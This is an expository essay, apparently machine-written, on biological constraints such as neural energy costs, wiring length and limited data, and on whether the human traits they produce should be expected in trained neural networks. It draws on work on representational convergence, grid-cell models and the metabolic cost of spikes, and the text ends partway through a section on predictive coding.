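# Biological constraints that AI training lacks, and the human traits that depend on them

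## How brains and trained networks come to be the way they are

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on numbers adjusted by a training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. These networks are loosely modelled on the brain, and they can now write, program, prove theorems and hold conversations. They may not share other human traits, such as tiredness, boredom or fear of damage, because human brains came about under conditions that hardly affect a network in training. A brain has to run on little energy, fit inside a skull, work with unreliable parts and keep a body alive. It grows slowly from a small genome, inherited from ancestors who managed to reproduce.

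Here, a constraint is a penalty or limit, other than the task itself, that restricts which solutions a brain or network can reach. A trait is any feature of human minds or brains, from the tuning of a single neuron to fear or boredom. If a trait exists only because of some constraint, we have less reason to expect it in a system that developed without that constraint.

### Neurons, units and training

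Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, collect electrical input from other neurons. When a neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief pulse of nearly constant size that travels down a fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the narrow gap where the axon meets another cell, the spike can release a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in synapse strength. According to *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column in the magazine The Transmitter, spikes take most of the energy that neurons use, and many of them release no chemical when they reach a synapse.

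An artificial unit is much simpler. It receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b. The sum is the unit's preactivation, z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z, commonly max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a graded number, whereas a neuron sends a series of near-identical pulses. The weights do roughly the job of synapses. Units are usually arranged in layers, each taking its input from the layer before. In a recurrent network, units also receive their own earlier outputs, which lets the network carry information through time.

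Training usually starts from random weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly, and the procedure tries to make it small. Write θ for the whole list of weights and L(θ) for the loss. Gradient descent works out how L would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and α sets the step size. A training run repeats this update many times on different batches of data. The finished network depends on its design, its starting weights, the data, the loss and the update rule. A biological constraint can affect the network only through one of these. Engineers can include such a constraint by adding it to the loss as an extra term.

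A language model's training data is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Grammar, facts, styles of argument and the habits of the people who wrote the text all help with prediction, so the model learns a good deal about each. Developers then usually train it further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks a proof or runs code.

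### Two histories

A person's abilities come from two processes, one nested inside the other. Over many generations natural selection changed the genome that guides a brain's growth, and within one life learning changes the synapses. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares this arrangement with metalearning, a technique in which an outer loop searches for starting weights from which an inner loop can learn quickly. One popular version minimises

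L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The inner loop updates the starting weights θ with one step of gradient descent on task t, which gives φₜ. The outer loop evaluates θ only by how well these updated weights perform across all the tasks. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to learning within a lifetime. Ordinary training has a single loop, which has to produce both what people inherit from evolution and what they learn for themselves. This helps explain why it needs so much data.

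Natural selection is only loosely analogous to training a network. It does not compute gradients, and the genome parents pass on is far too small to list a brain's connections. What a person has learned disappears at death unless they have told or shown somebody. A training run, by contrast, produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, run thousands of copies at once, or start the next round of training from it.

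### Why anyone expects convergence

Because brains and networks have such different histories, any close resemblance between them needs an explanation. The usual one is convergence, in which two systems independently arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. For example, many neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond best to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. Units with much the same tuning appear in the early layers of networks trained only to name the objects in photographs. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) single out this result as especially striking in *Contravariance Theory*.

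Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, put the reasoning in general form and called it the contravariance principle. The harder a task, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike any two of those systems are likely to be. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, but most of them can't sort real photographs into a thousand categories. The principle would explain why networks trained on photographs predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex so well, even though their training used no brain recordings.

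Cao and Yamins themselves call the principle a tautology, but only its claim about the number of solutions is tautological. If every solution to A also solves B, then A has no more solutions than B. A's solutions may still differ more from one another, just as removing the middle of a crowd leaves fewer people who are, on average, further apart. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, makes the same objection, that a few very different solutions amount to more variety than many nearly identical ones.

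In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim of this kind. They hypothesize that networks with different designs and objectives, even those trained only on images and those trained only on text, are approaching one shared representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input, and they compare representations by which inputs lie close together in each. One of their arguments is contravariance, the idea that a network can use fewer representations if it has to do many tasks. They also expect larger networks to come closer to the best solution, and point out that training tends toward simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks.

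For one family of learners they derive the end point. Suppose that every observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world. The similarity that the learner assigns to two items a and b then settles, up to a constant, at

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would produce. The value is the same whether the events arrive as pixels or as words, so both kinds of learner end up with the same geometry. Colour offers some support, since models of text arrange colour words roughly as human observers perceive the colours. Huh and colleagues include brains in the argument, because brains and machines both have to extract the structure in images, speech and sound. They also concede that a picture and a sentence seldom carry the same information. Nobody can photograph a belief in free speech.

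### What the tests have found

To measure agreement between vision models and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours using a vision model, found its caption's ten nearest neighbours using a language model, and counted the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

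In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even between unrelated representations. Wide layers produce similarity by chance, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled result. Measures of overall geometry then correlated much less with language ability; for one standard measure, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

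Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this much amounts to convergence. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1% of the collection, and may share only a broad category with it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models that worked on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Recent language models have also stopped following the upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a shared representation should also hold up in finer comparisons. Both kinds of model separate cars from dogs, but among cars, a vision model may group by pose and a language model by make. A system that learned from text and an animal that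 learned through eyes, ears and skin presumably differ at least as much.

The contravariance principle had little direct evidence until Huang, Singh and colleagues tested it in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025). They trained 3,400 small recurrent networks, starting from different random weights, on four tasks from neuroscience, such as holding a value in memory across a delay or tracking a position from speed and direction. They then made the tasks harder, for instance by lengthening the delay or requiring a second answer. On harder tasks, the networks' activity over time became more alike, as the principle predicts, but their weights became less alike.

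Similar activity does not guarantee similar behaviour either. In a summary under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) report that when training pushed networks to reshape their internal features more thoroughly, their activity was more alike, but their behaviour differed more on sequences twice as long as those in training.

Huh and colleagues expect convergence from large networks, whereas Cao and Yamins recommend networks just big enough for the task. The experiment favours large networks, because wider ones were more alike in activity, weights and behaviour when the strength of feature learning was held constant.

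Yamins and Nayebi's theorems concern minimal networks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if single units match one to one, apart from scale. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units that a layer must use to solve it. For two minimal networks on a hard enough task, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one. Weak alignment at the final layer alone implies weak alignment at all earlier layers. The reason is easiest to see with units that compute max(0, z). Each unit that the task uses puts a kink in the network's response where z crosses zero. A linear map can't smooth out a kink, so the two networks' kinks must coincide.

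They infer from this that convergent evolution is "probably inevitable". That goes well beyond the theorems, which compare networks that have similar layered designs, perform the same task, and have no more units than the task needs. Nobody has shown that a cortex or a large language model meets those conditions.

Every version of the argument covers only what the shared task demands. Cao and Yamins acknowledge this limit, and they expect solutions to differ where the problems differ. Evolution, for instance, had to work within metabolic and developmental limits and with a given stock of biochemical parts. Some features of brains may also be accidents of ancestry, one workable arrangement among several, in which case there is no particular reason to expect a network to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues found that penalties pushing networks toward sparse or simple connections also made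 them more alike, even though the task was unchanged. A constraint from outside the task can therefore also select a solution, and a network trained without that constraint may arrive at a different one.

### Griffiths's three limitations

Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, starts with the differences between people and AI systems. A standard method in cognitive science is to describe the problem that a mental ability solves, work out the ideal solution, and use it to explain what people do. Griffiths applies this method to human problems in general and finds three limits common to all of them.

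People have limited time to learn. They had to recognise dangers such as tigers from far fewer than thousands of examples, and even a whole life offers well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths converts into over 5,000 years of uninterrupted speech. Learners with as little data as people have need strong inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some conclusions over others before the evidence settles the matter. People also have limited computation, because each has a single brain of fixed capacity, so they break problems into parts and set themselves subgoals. Their communication is limited too, because no one can copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and culture.

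Human limits make one another worse. Griffiths remarks that dying might not be such a bad outcome for a system that could pass its experience to another copy. AI developers can buy more data and processors, and they can copy the trained system. Griffiths concludes that systems without these limits might well lack the traits that follow from them, and would be intelligent in a different way. Conversely, a space probe with little power, a slow link to Earth and decisions to make on its own faces much the same problems as a person, and might come to resemble one.

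This is a good argument about why people have certain traits, but a weaker forecast about machines, because a trait that comes from a limit in people could arise in a machine another way, and the text that language models learn from is full of human traits. The list is also abstract enough to fit any short-lived creature with one brain and no way to copy it, and it leaves out the resources that signals use, the needs of a body and what ancestors passed on. In the research agenda *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) widens the list to include senses, possible actions and energy, and proposes measuring a system's distance from human constraints separately from its capability. Two systems with equal test scores could then differ greatly in how human they are.

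The table lists the main biological constraints alongside what AI training usually has instead. Some entries on the right are counterpart constraints, meaning costs or limits in AI training or hardware that resemble a biological constraint.

| Constraint | How it acts on brains | What AI training usually has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost of signals | Every spike draws on a small supply of energy | No charge for activity in the loss; developers pay for electricity |
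| Length of wiring | Long fibres take up space and material and delay signals | Connections without length in the software; real distances on and between chips |
| Noise | Neurons, synapses and muscles vary from one occasion to the next | Nearly exact arithmetic, plus any noise that engineers add |
| Limited memory and computation | One brain of fixed size, which can hold little in mind at once | More chips and long inputs, with some penalties on long outputs |
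| No copying of minds | Experience stays in one head unless its owner tells or shows others | Exact copies of the weights |
| A body | It needs movement, food, warmth and protection from injury | For a language model, no body at all |
| Slow growth | Brain, senses and limbs mature while the child is already learning | A network at full size from the first step |
| Small genome | Whatever is inborn has to fit into it | Starting weights that are random or copied whole from an earlier model |
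| Natural selection | Tendencies that helped ancestors to reproduce became common | A loss and rewards that developers choose |

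## When a missing constraint predicts a missing trait

The table of constraints invites an inference. With T for a trait and C for a constraint, it runs:

1. Humans have T because of C.
2. An AI system developed without C.
3. So we should not expect T in the system.

This deduction is invalid. The first premise is that C, along with everything else about people, produced T. The conclusion requires a stronger premise, that nothing except C can produce T. Rain makes streets wet, for example, but a street can also get wet on a dry day when somebody washes a car.

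### Four other ways to get a trait

An AI model can acquire a trait without the biological constraint behind it in four ways. The task may require the trait. Vision networks, for example, develop edge-tuned units even though their training doesn't penalize energy use or wiring. A similar constraint in training may produce it, as when a penalty on long outputs makes a model brief, much as the effort of speaking does with people. The model may learn it from human text in the training data. Or developers may train it in, on purpose or by accident, through the example conversations they use and the answers they reward.

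An invented example shows how much these can matter. Suppose that people grow impatient in long conversations because their time and energy are limited, and that we want to know whether a chatbot will too. Give the task a 0.1 chance of producing impatience, a counterpart constraint 0.1, human text 0.6 and the developers' training 0.2, and suppose that the four are independent. The chatbot lacks the trait only if all four fail to produce it, so

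P(T) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74

Now take a network that learns a board game by playing against itself. It sees no human text and its developers reward only winning, which leaves the task and the counterpart constraint:

P(T) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Both systems lack the human constraint, but the trait is likely in one and unlikely in the other.

The independence assumption is doubtful because developers who notice a trait that came from text may encourage it. Without that assumption, P(T) could lie between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities, which is 0.6 to 1 for the chatbot and 0.1 to 0.2 for the game player. The chatbot is still more likely to have the trait. The formula also doesn't account for removal, and developers do train traits out of their models.

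### What human text carries

Human text gets the largest number in the example because people have written about almost every human trait, usually while they had it. A model that predicts a tired person's diary well has learned something about how tired people write, although it has no muscles to tire. In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) attribute most of the reported similarities between people and language models to training on human data. They compare these models with networks that were never trained on human language and had to invent their own signals.

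In human languages, common words tend to be short, which the linguist George Zipf attributed to speakers saving effort. Neural networks that invented their own signals made them long until researchers penalised length. The usual training loss of a language model doesn't penalise length either, but the model still uses short words for common things because it learned from text by people who did. The length of its answers, however, depends partly on human raters, who tend to judge longer answers more helpful, so training on their ratings can make the model wordier.

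*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) investigates which stage of training produces human-like traits, using 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). The researchers first finetuned the same pretrained models (trained them further) on the same instructions with different random seeds, to see how much the biases varied by chance. They then swapped the instructions, so that each model trained on data originally used for a model with different biases. A bias that comes from the instructions should move with them, while one that comes from pretraining should stay with the model. The paper concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them.

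A model gets most of its human text during pretraining, so this fits the idea that the biases come from that text, but doesn't prove it. A bias that is present after pretraining might also come from the network's design or from the task of predicting words. Separating these explanations would require pretraining a model on text free of the bias, which would be hard to collect.

### Adding the constraint on purpose

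The first premise of the inference, that people have the trait because of the constraint, also needs evidence. Nobody can raise a child without energy costs, but researchers can add a cost to an artificial network. In an added-constraint experiment they train otherwise identical networks with and without the constraint and check which ones develop the trait. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, write the loss for such an experiment as

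L_total = L_task + γ L_constraint

Here L_task measures errors on the task, and L_constraint measures how much the network uses whatever is penalized, such as activity or long connections. The number γ sets the weight of the penalty. At γ = 0 the network is an ordinary one. If γ is very large, training lowers the total most by reducing the penalty, even if the network then fails at the task, so a network with a large penalty on activity ends up with no activity.

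At moderate prices the constraint mainly decides between solutions that do the task about equally well. Imagine a network with only two connections, of weights w₁ and w₂, that both carry the input 1 to a single output, which should also be 1. Any weights that add up to 1 will do. Now make the second connection three times as long as the first and charge for length:

L_total = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(|w₁| + 3|w₂|)

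With γ = 0.02, the minimum is at w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0. Training has removed the long connection and made the output wrong by 1%. Someone who saw only the output would hardly notice, but the wiring is very different from what it might have been.

The possible outcomes of an added-constraint experiment support different conclusions:

| With the constraint | Without it | What follows for these networks and this task |
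|---|---|---|
| Trait appears | Trait absent | The constraint is sufficient, given the rest of the set-up, and nothing else in the set-up produces the trait |
| Trait appears | Trait appears | The constraint is not necessary |
| Trait absent | Trait absent | The constraint is not sufficient at the strengths tried |
| Trait absent | Trait appears | The constraint prevents the trait |

The inference about AI requires the constraint to be necessary in general, but none of these outcomes can show that, because some other, untested constraint might also produce the trait. It is easier to refute the claim that the trait depends on the constraint, because one network that has the trait without the constraint is enough.

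Sheeran and colleagues came close to refuting such a prediction for modularity, the division of a network into groups with dense connections inside and few between. Networks with a penalty on the distance between connected units became modular, and networks with a penalty only on the total strength of their connections did too, to a lesser degree. Modules can therefore form without a distance penalty, although that penalty affected which modules formed.

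### Controls and limits

Even if a trait appears only with the constraint, the biological part of the constraint may not be responsible. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*. Each of their networks had one unit for each of 100 regions in the left half of the brain, and learned to remember a stimulus and pick out its match from three later ones. One set of networks had no spatial constraint. Another received input only through visual regions and gave its answers only from a group of association regions. A further set had both restrictions and a penalty that shaped connections according to the real distances between regions. The researchers tested how well each network's five main patterns of activity accounted for brain scans of 100 people doing a different memory task.

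Any five patterns will account for some of a brain scan, so Beyh and colleagues compared each network with 1,000 random sets of five patterns. Networks with the real distances scored on average 5.5 standard deviations above this baseline, and the other two sets of networks scored about zero. The researchers then retrained 200 networks on distances that kept the smoothness of the brain's layout but no longer matched its anatomy. These networks scored 3.4 standard deviations above the baseline, so a good part of the effect requires only some smooth layout, and the rest depends on where human brain regions actually are. When the researchers replaced the task input with random noise, most of the activity that matched the scans still appeared, though the task added something that noise did not.

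Task performance has to match as well, because a network that does a task badly may have unusual activity for that reason alone. The networks without spatial constraints reached 92% accuracy, those with restricted input and output reached 74%, and those with both restricted input and output and real distances reached 76%, so the fair comparison is between the last two. The networks without any geometry learned fastest and best, so Beyh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that geometry is necessary, though not sufficient, for a brain to learn a task.

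A more general problem is that these networks are small. Sheeran and colleagues also used 100 units, and they name size as a limitation. *Paying the Price for Reach*, a study of wiring penalties, found that networks of 100 or more units reacted differently to strong penalties than networks of 50 did. If doubling the size can change the result, we can't be confident that these findings apply to models with billions of weights.

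The penalties used in training are also only approximations of biological constraints, and the choice of penalty can decide the result. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits presented in a predictable order and penalised them for using energy. When the penalty fell on preactivation, the networks learned to predict the next digit and cancel it out. When it fell only on the units' outputs, the networks kept those outputs low through strong, imprecise inhibition, which would use a lot of energy in a brain. Had the researchers tested only the penalty on outputs, they might have concluded that saving energy doesn't lead to sharp prediction. A result is more reliable when different penalties produce it, and there is some agreement here. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding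 properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* reports the same kind of prediction with a penalty on the voltages inside simulated neurons, and only in the networks that had the penalty.

Different constraints may each produce the same trait. Penalizing strong connections and penalizing long ones both produce modules in artificial networks, so experiments on those networks can't show which constraint produced the modules in brains.

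### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have argued for years about what trained networks reveal about grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies much of the hippocampus's input. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and a rat has only a handful of them. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

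Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that this arrangement helps animals with path integration, which means keeping track of where they are by adding up their own movements. Within a module, the currently active cell and the animal's next step together determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. Several modules with different spacings can together distinguish many more places than the same neurons could if each stood for one place. Experiments on mice support the link between grid cells and path integration, since disrupting the grid cells while leaving other spatial cells intact made the animals worse at it.

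From 2018 onwards, several groups trained recurrent networks to do path integration and reported units that resembled grid cells, which looked like convergence with the brain. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reported that such networks develop hexagonal grids if their units can't have negative outputs. This is a mild biological constraint, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. The paper also showed that a random baseline matters, because the supposed grid cells in one of the 2018 models scored no higher on a standard measure of grid-likeness than smoothed random noise.

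In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) had already tested earlier claims of this kind by training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned path integration, with errors under 10 cm in a simulated arena 2.2 m wide, but few developed anything like grid cells. This was true even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to qualify and the search concentrated on settings that had worked before.

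Whether a network developed grids depended on the form in which it had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates developed none. Others had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that respond at particular locations. These networks also developed no grids when each simulated cell's response was a simple bump around its preferred location. Grids appeared when the bump also had a ring of suppression around it, which real place cells lack.

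Neither side disputes why the ring matters. Any spatial pattern is a sum of waves. A bump of width σ₁ contains waves of frequency k in proportion to exp(−σ₁²k²/2), which is largest at k = 0, where nothing repeats. Subtracting a wider bump, of width σ₂ and the same total size, creates the ring and changes the amount to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and then falls. Training favours waves near the peak, and three waves of equal length at 60° to one another make a hexagonal lattice. The two widths determine the peak, so choosing them also sets the spacing of the grid.

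In the networks Schaeffer and colleagues trained, the grid spacing followed the width of the target, as expected, and almost every network had a single module. With a slightly different ringed target, one run out of 1,086 produced better grids than the standard target did, but two more runs with the same settings and different random seeds failed. When the simulated place cells varied in size and had several preferred spots, as real ones do, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but had no grids.

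Sorscher and colleagues openly treat the ring as essential, along with non-negative outputs. In all three designs they tested, broad simple bumps produced square lattices, ringed bumps produced irregular patterns, and ringed bumps combined with non-negative outputs produced hexagons. But one of the three designs did no path integration, which helps the critics' case.

Sorscher and colleagues also replied to the criticism. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarize the reply's main points: the existing theory already covered the critics' results, grids survive changes in the width of the target, and simple bumps can also produce grids with the right settings. They answer that the reply varied the width only between 11 and 13 cm, whereas grids appear and disappear between 8 and 20 cm. The new code for simple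 bumps produced square lattices that depended on a high rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared and path integration remained good.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that learning path integration is not enough to produce grid cells, but it does seem to be part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington find that models that only encode position efficiently produce lattices at mixed orientations, many of them 30° apart, and that adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. For several modules to emerge, the loss must also stop rewarding the network for further separating places that it already separates well. Dorrell and Whittington have a stake in this explanation, since they helped build one of the only two models they know of that produce several modules. They combine path integration, a precise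 code for position and biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing, though they grant that the exact list is unsettled. A shortage of neurons belongs on the list too, because every version of their model produced place cells instead when there were more neurons than places to distinguish.

All the modellers already knew what a grid cell looks like. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that these networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already found them. Researchers who add constraints also risk reproducing a known trait that their model would not have predicted if they keep adjusting the set-up until the trait appears. Their results deserve more trust when they also report the settings at which the trait does not appear.

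### Behaviour and the machinery behind it

The thousands of networks without grid cells could still track their position. Path integration is a behaviour, and the lattice is one way of implementing it. Limits on firing and on the number of neurons help to explain the lattice, but not why an animal needs to track its position. Without those limits, the lattice may disappear while the behaviour remains. Dorrell and Whittington even describe networks that have grid units but can manage without them, because units with striped firing patterns do the path integration.

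Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs needs some representation of round red objects, so we can expect one in brains and networks alike. But that representation can be spread over individual neurons in many ways, so we shouldn't expect brains and networks to do it the same way unless they share further constraints or only one way works for the task.

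Other constraints explain why a behaviour exists. If Zipf was right, people shorten common words because speaking takes effort, and they would have much less reason to do so if speaking were effortless. When a constraint of this kind is missing, the behaviour will be missing too unless something else produces it.

Training on human text can give a language model a human behaviour without the constraint that produces it in people, but it is unlikely to give the model the human implementation. A model can learn from neuroscience papers what a grid cell is without developing any, and developers seldom reward a particular firing pattern. For traits of implementation, a language model is therefore in much the same position as the invented game player, and a missing constraint is a fairly good reason to expect a missing trait. It is a poor reason to expect a model to lack behaviour that people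 often write about, since the model may produce that behaviour by a different mechanism. For example, a model can write like a tired person although no resource in it is running low.

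## The energy cost of neural signals

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of its resting energy use, or roughly 20 watts. In early childhood, that share can reach half. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews where this energy goes. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, signalling uses about 70% of the energy, and synaptic transmission alone uses 49%. Much of the rest maintains the resting voltage that keeps a neuron ready to fire. White matter, which is mainly long-range fibres, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling.

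Neural signals use energy because they let charged atoms, called ions, flow across the cell's membrane, and pumps must push them back. The pumps use one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions they move. The brain stores very little energy and depends on a steady supply of glucose from the blood. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, so mental fatigue is unlikely to be a simple shortage of fuel.

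### What a spike costs

A single spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, according to *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003). The average neuron there makes 17,500 synapses, and the cells that receive its signal use about half of the spike's energy. Sending the pulse along the axon uses another third. Lennie subtracted the brain's fixed energy use from its total and divided the remainder by the energy used per spike. He found enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

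Neurons at work fire much faster than that. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, which is a rate of 50 per second, the share of neurons that can send one at any moment is

0.16 / 50 ≈ 1/312

These figures are uncertain. When Lennie chose every assumption to lower the energy needed per spike, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average of 4 per second, 25 times Lennie's main estimate. Part of the gap may come from the recordings, because electrodes find active neurons more easily than silent ones, as Lennie points out. Even 4 per second is far below the 250 per second at which a neuron could send the most information, according to Quanta Magazine.

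Researchers also disagree about how the brain's energy use is divided between computation and communication. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that computation in the human cortex uses only about 0.1 watts, while communication uses about 3.5. They count combining inputs as computation, and sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication. Lennie attributes a much larger share to the receiving cells, so the ratio of 35 to 1 depends heavily on the assumptions. In all these estimates, however, signals use enough energy to limit how many neurons can be active at once.

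### Why it pays to have most neurons silent

A silent neuron also carries information, because the receiver learns that it did not fire. Suppose that over some short interval a silent neuron costs 1 unit of energy and an active one costs r, and that a fraction p of the neurons are active, independently of one another. Each neuron then carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, and the information per unit of energy is

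H(p) / (1 − p + rp)

If an active neuron uses no more energy than a silent one (r = 1), the best value of p is 50%, which makes each neuron as unpredictable as a coin toss. The best value falls to about one in six at r = 10 and about 3% at r = 100. At r = 100, a code with 3% of the neurons active carries about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy as one with half of them active.

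Lennie estimates that firing 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds takes a neuron over 100 times as much energy as maintaining its resting voltage. Lennie also cites an analysis by Levy and Robert Baxter in which the optimal share of neurons firing strongly is about 3%. The cortex doesn't have enough energy to sustain even that share everywhere at once. If 3% of the neurons in active areas were firing strongly, those areas could make up less than a tenth of the cortex. Lennie suggests this is one reason people need selective attention.

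The formula treats each neuron as on or off, but a brain could also save energy by having many neurons fire a little. If energy use depends only on the total number of spikes, spreading them across many neurons takes no more energy than concentrating them in a few. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* argues from the 35 to 1 ratio that a neuron must send enough information to justify the energy it uses to communicate, which favours a few vigorous neurons. This argument requires each active neuron to use a fixed amount of energy in addition to what it uses per spike. The ratio alone doesn't establish that, because most of the energy used for communication could still depend on the number of spikes.

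### Coarser vision on less food

If energy limits how precisely a brain represents things, an animal short of food should represent them less precisely. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) tested this in male mice in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. Over two to three weeks, they reduced one group to 85% of its normal body weight, while a control group ate freely. All the mice ate their fill shortly before the recordings, so any difference came from the long shortage rather than from hunger at the time.

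In the visual cortex of the underfed mice, the currents that excite neurons were 29% smaller, as was the energy needed to reverse them. The neurons still fired as often as those of the control group because two changes made up for the weaker currents. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so the same current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike.

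But these changes also amplified random fluctuations in voltage. A neuron that responded most to vertical stripes now fired more often when the stripes were tilted, and the average neuron responded to a 32% wider range of angles. The researchers could still use the combined activity of many neurons to tell an outdoor scene from a view of the home cage, but they did worse at telling similar scenes apart. In a water maze, mice had to swim towards one striped pattern and away from another. Underfed mice did as well as the others when the stripes' angles differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees there was no clear difference between the groups.

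The signal for these changes seems to be leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. When Padamsey and colleagues gave leptin to underfed mice for ten days, sharp tuning returned even though the mice were still short of food, so the brain had evidently been saving energy rather than failing for lack of it.

The effect may be weaker in females. In the follow-up *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a standard measure of selectivity for angle fell by 27% in males and by 13% in females. The drop in females was not statistically significant, but the experiment included nine underfed and seven control females, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

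### Prediction as a way to save energy

A brain can also save energy by not responding to what it already expects. According to the theory of predictive coding, higher brain areas predict the input of lower ones and inhibit it, so mainly prediction errors travel onwards. Modellers used to build this arrangement into their networks by hand. Ali and colleagues, whose experiment with handwritten digits showed how much the choice of penalty matters, asked whether it would emerge from a penalty on energy use alone.

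Their recurrent networks had 784 units, one for each pixel of the image. At each time step t,

a_t = W h_{t−1} + x_t and h_t = max(0, a_t)

where x_t is the image, a_t the list of preactivations, h_t the units' outputs and W the weights between units. The loss was simply the average size of the preactivations, ignoring sign, over all units and ten images. The networks had no other task. They could not save energy by ignoring the images, because the link from each pixel to its unit was fixed. The digits came in numerical order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9, and in a different handwriting each time. A network could therefore learn which digit came next, but not exactly how it would look.

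The researchers looked for two kinds of unit in the trained networks. Prediction units were those whose preactivation stayed reliably away from zero at the end of a sequence, since a unit that uses energy in a network trained to save it presumably does something useful. Error units were those that responded differently when a wrong digit appeared in the sequence. On average, the researchers found about 17 prediction units and 552 error units per network, along with a few that met both definitions. The prediction units were mostly near the edges of the image, where the pixels are almost always black and the units were needed for little else.

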